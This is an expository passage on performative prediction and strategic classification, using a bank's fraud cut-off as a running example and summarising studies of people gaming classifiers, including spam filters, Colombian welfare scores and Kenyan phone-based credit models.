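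They illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, and heads then comes up 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), although heads comes up only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the miscalibration raises it. So perfect calibration after deployment doesn't show that a model is the best one available.

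Their main theorem says when repeated retraining converges. It uses three numbers:

- ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. (The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one into the other.)
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss function can change when the parameters or the data change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function in the parameters.

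Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks geometrically when this factor is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped. They also prove that a stable model is close to an optimal one when ε is small. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, the two models are at most 2Lε/γ apart.

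The theorem requires a smooth loss, so it doesn't apply directly to retuning a cut-off, where the cost of a payment jumps when the cut-off passes its score. But the same reasoning works in the running example. Near 1.80, each retuning multiplies the distance from the stable cut-off by about 0.47 when prevalence follows the miss rate, so the cut-off converges to the stable value. When prevalence follows the cube of the miss rate, the multiplier is about 1.4 and the cut-off moves further away with each retuning.

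If the bank moved only halfway to the new best cut-off each time, the 1.4 would fall to 0.2 and the swings would die away. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) use a more refined version of this idea, retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one, and prove that this converges for a broader class of problems. Neither method moves the stable point closer to the optimum.

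Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same distribution whenever the bank deploys it. This assumption would fail if criminals remembered last year's tricks. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records in their experiment but generated the applicants' reactions with a formula, so the experiment tests the mathematics of retraining, not how borrowers behave.

### Changing the score but not the class

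In the examples so far, some people stopped committing fraud when the cut-off became stricter. People can also change their score without changing their true class. Whether moving the cut-off helps then depends on who can do this.

Suppose everyone, honest or not, can lower their score by up to 0.5 and will do so if it gets their payment through. The bank can respond by lowering its cut-off from 1.80 to 1.30. It then flags only people who originally scored above 1.80, so its errors and costs are the same as before anyone reacted. But the roughly 600 honest customers in each batch who originally scored between 1.30 and 1.80 now have to lower their scores to avoid being flagged.

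If only the fraudsters can lower their scores, the gap between the classes in effect shrinks from 2 to 1.5. A batch then costs about 1,590 instead of 1,197, and moving the cut-off saves less than 1.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies the case where everyone can react. A decision-maker publishes a classifier, and people can then change their features, at a cost, to get accepted. In the paper's example, a school finds that pupils from homes with many books do better, so it selects pupils by the number of books at home, but parents can buy more books. If 100 books is the right standard and a place is worth the price of 50 more books to every family, the school should require 150. Hardt and colleagues prove that such a shifted cut-off is nearly optimal whenever the cost of a change is the difference between the costs of the two states (or zero if the new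 state costs less). The cut-off has to be on the scale of those costs, which may not be the scale of the original score.

For general cost functions, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even a local optimum can't be found in polynomial time unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. Hardt and colleagues also assume that the Jury knows what each change costs. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost function was partly wrong, but they simulated the gaming.

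Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, studied the other case, in which only the positives react. They simulated a spammer who could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message to fool a naive Bayes filter. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the words were added and all 481 afterwards. They then built a filter that anticipates the disguise by adding up the probabilities of all the spam messages the spammer would have turned into the one it receives. This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. Replacing words with synonyms worked better against the new filter, getting 164 messages past it, compared with 408 past the ordinary one.

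This recovery depends on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, that the spammer believes the filter is naive, and that the original training data contain no disguised spam. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides continue adapting, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and they became useful to the spammer again.

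The usual defence is to keep the classifier secret, but Hardt and colleagues warn that information about it leaks and that outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. Another defence is to choose at random among several classifiers, just as the bank randomises its checks in the inspection game. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) proves that the best random mixture is never worse than the best fixed classifier and can be strictly better, because people don't know which classifier will be used.

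### Evidence from Colombia and Kenya

Colombia gave every poor household a score from 0 to 100 and offered subsidized health insurance to urban families with scores of 47 or less. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. After local officials learned the scoring formula, sometime after July 1997, the number of families at each score dropped sharply just above 47. Household surveys that nobody had a reason to manipulate showed no such drop, so it didn't reflect a real change in poverty. Camacho and Conover also looked for places where suspiciously many families gave almost identical answers in the same month, and 97% of those families scored below 47. The drop was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians were changing families' scores to win votes.

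*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers first paid people to change particular habits, to find out how hard each was to fake. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and average call length was easier to change than the variability of call length. The researchers then built a model that relied less on habits that were easy to fake. To test it, they offered participants money if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Telling participants how the rule worked reduced the accuracy of standard models by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the new model.

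These costs came from real people, which makes the experiment better evidence than the simulations. But the app predicted quantities such as income and didn't apply a cut-off, which would have given people just below it the most to gain. People also misjudge what a model rewards. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) found evidence of such biases in user studies and showed that they can leave a firm better or worse off than if everyone responded rationally.

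### Changing the class

Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, assume that people choose their true class but can't disguise it. Each person decides whether to commit a crime, and a court then sees a noisy signal of guilt. Punishment deters people only through the *difference* it makes to be guilty, which is

true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

False positives weaken deterrence because someone who may be punished anyway has less reason to stay honest. Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between a guilty person's chance of conviction and an innocent person's. This difference is largest if the court convicts whenever the signal is at least as likely from a guilty person as from an innocent one (a likelihood ratio of at least 1). Neither the crime rate nor the cost ratio affects this rule.

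In the running example, the rule gives the halfway cut-off of 1, where the difference is 0.68, compared with 0.54 at 1.80. (A stranger with a stolen card is different from Jung's defendants, because the bank can't flag a thief who never uses the card. Only the miss rate matters to that thief.)

The rule also differs from Elkan's in how it treats groups. If the signal depends on guilt in the same way in every group, one cut-off on the signal minimizes crime in all of them, and their error rates are equal. A common threshold on the probability of guilt would not minimize crime unless the groups had equal crime rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who take each person's risk as given, argue instead for equal probability thresholds. Jung and colleagues argue that people can't control their group's crime rate, so using it as evidence only distorts their incentives.

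However, their court cares only about the crime rate, not how many innocent people it punishes. In a group where 1% are guilty, it would convict people with as little as a 1% probability of guilt, and about 95% of those convicted would be innocent, as with the bank's halfway cut-off. A court that gave serious weight to false convictions would need a higher cut-off, and the best cut-off would then depend on the crime rate again.

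The result is theoretical, and it assumes that the court commits to its rule and that people know the rule. It still holds if police inspect some groups more than others, provided that the error rates include only the people they inspect. If the signals differ between groups, equal error rates no longer follow in general.

People can often choose between genuine improvement and manipulation. A loan applicant, for example, can pay off debts or hide them. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, model this choice and identify conditions under which a firm that anticipates it can both prevent manipulation and encourage genuine improvement.

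The bank can't tell the two responses apart by looking only at the payments it flags. It also has to check the ones it lets through. Suppose it keeps its cut-off at 1.80 and the number of frauds it catches per batch falls from 58 to 38. A third of the fraudsters may have given up, in which case it now misses 28 frauds instead of 42. Or they may all have learned to lower their scores by 0.5, in which case it misses 62.
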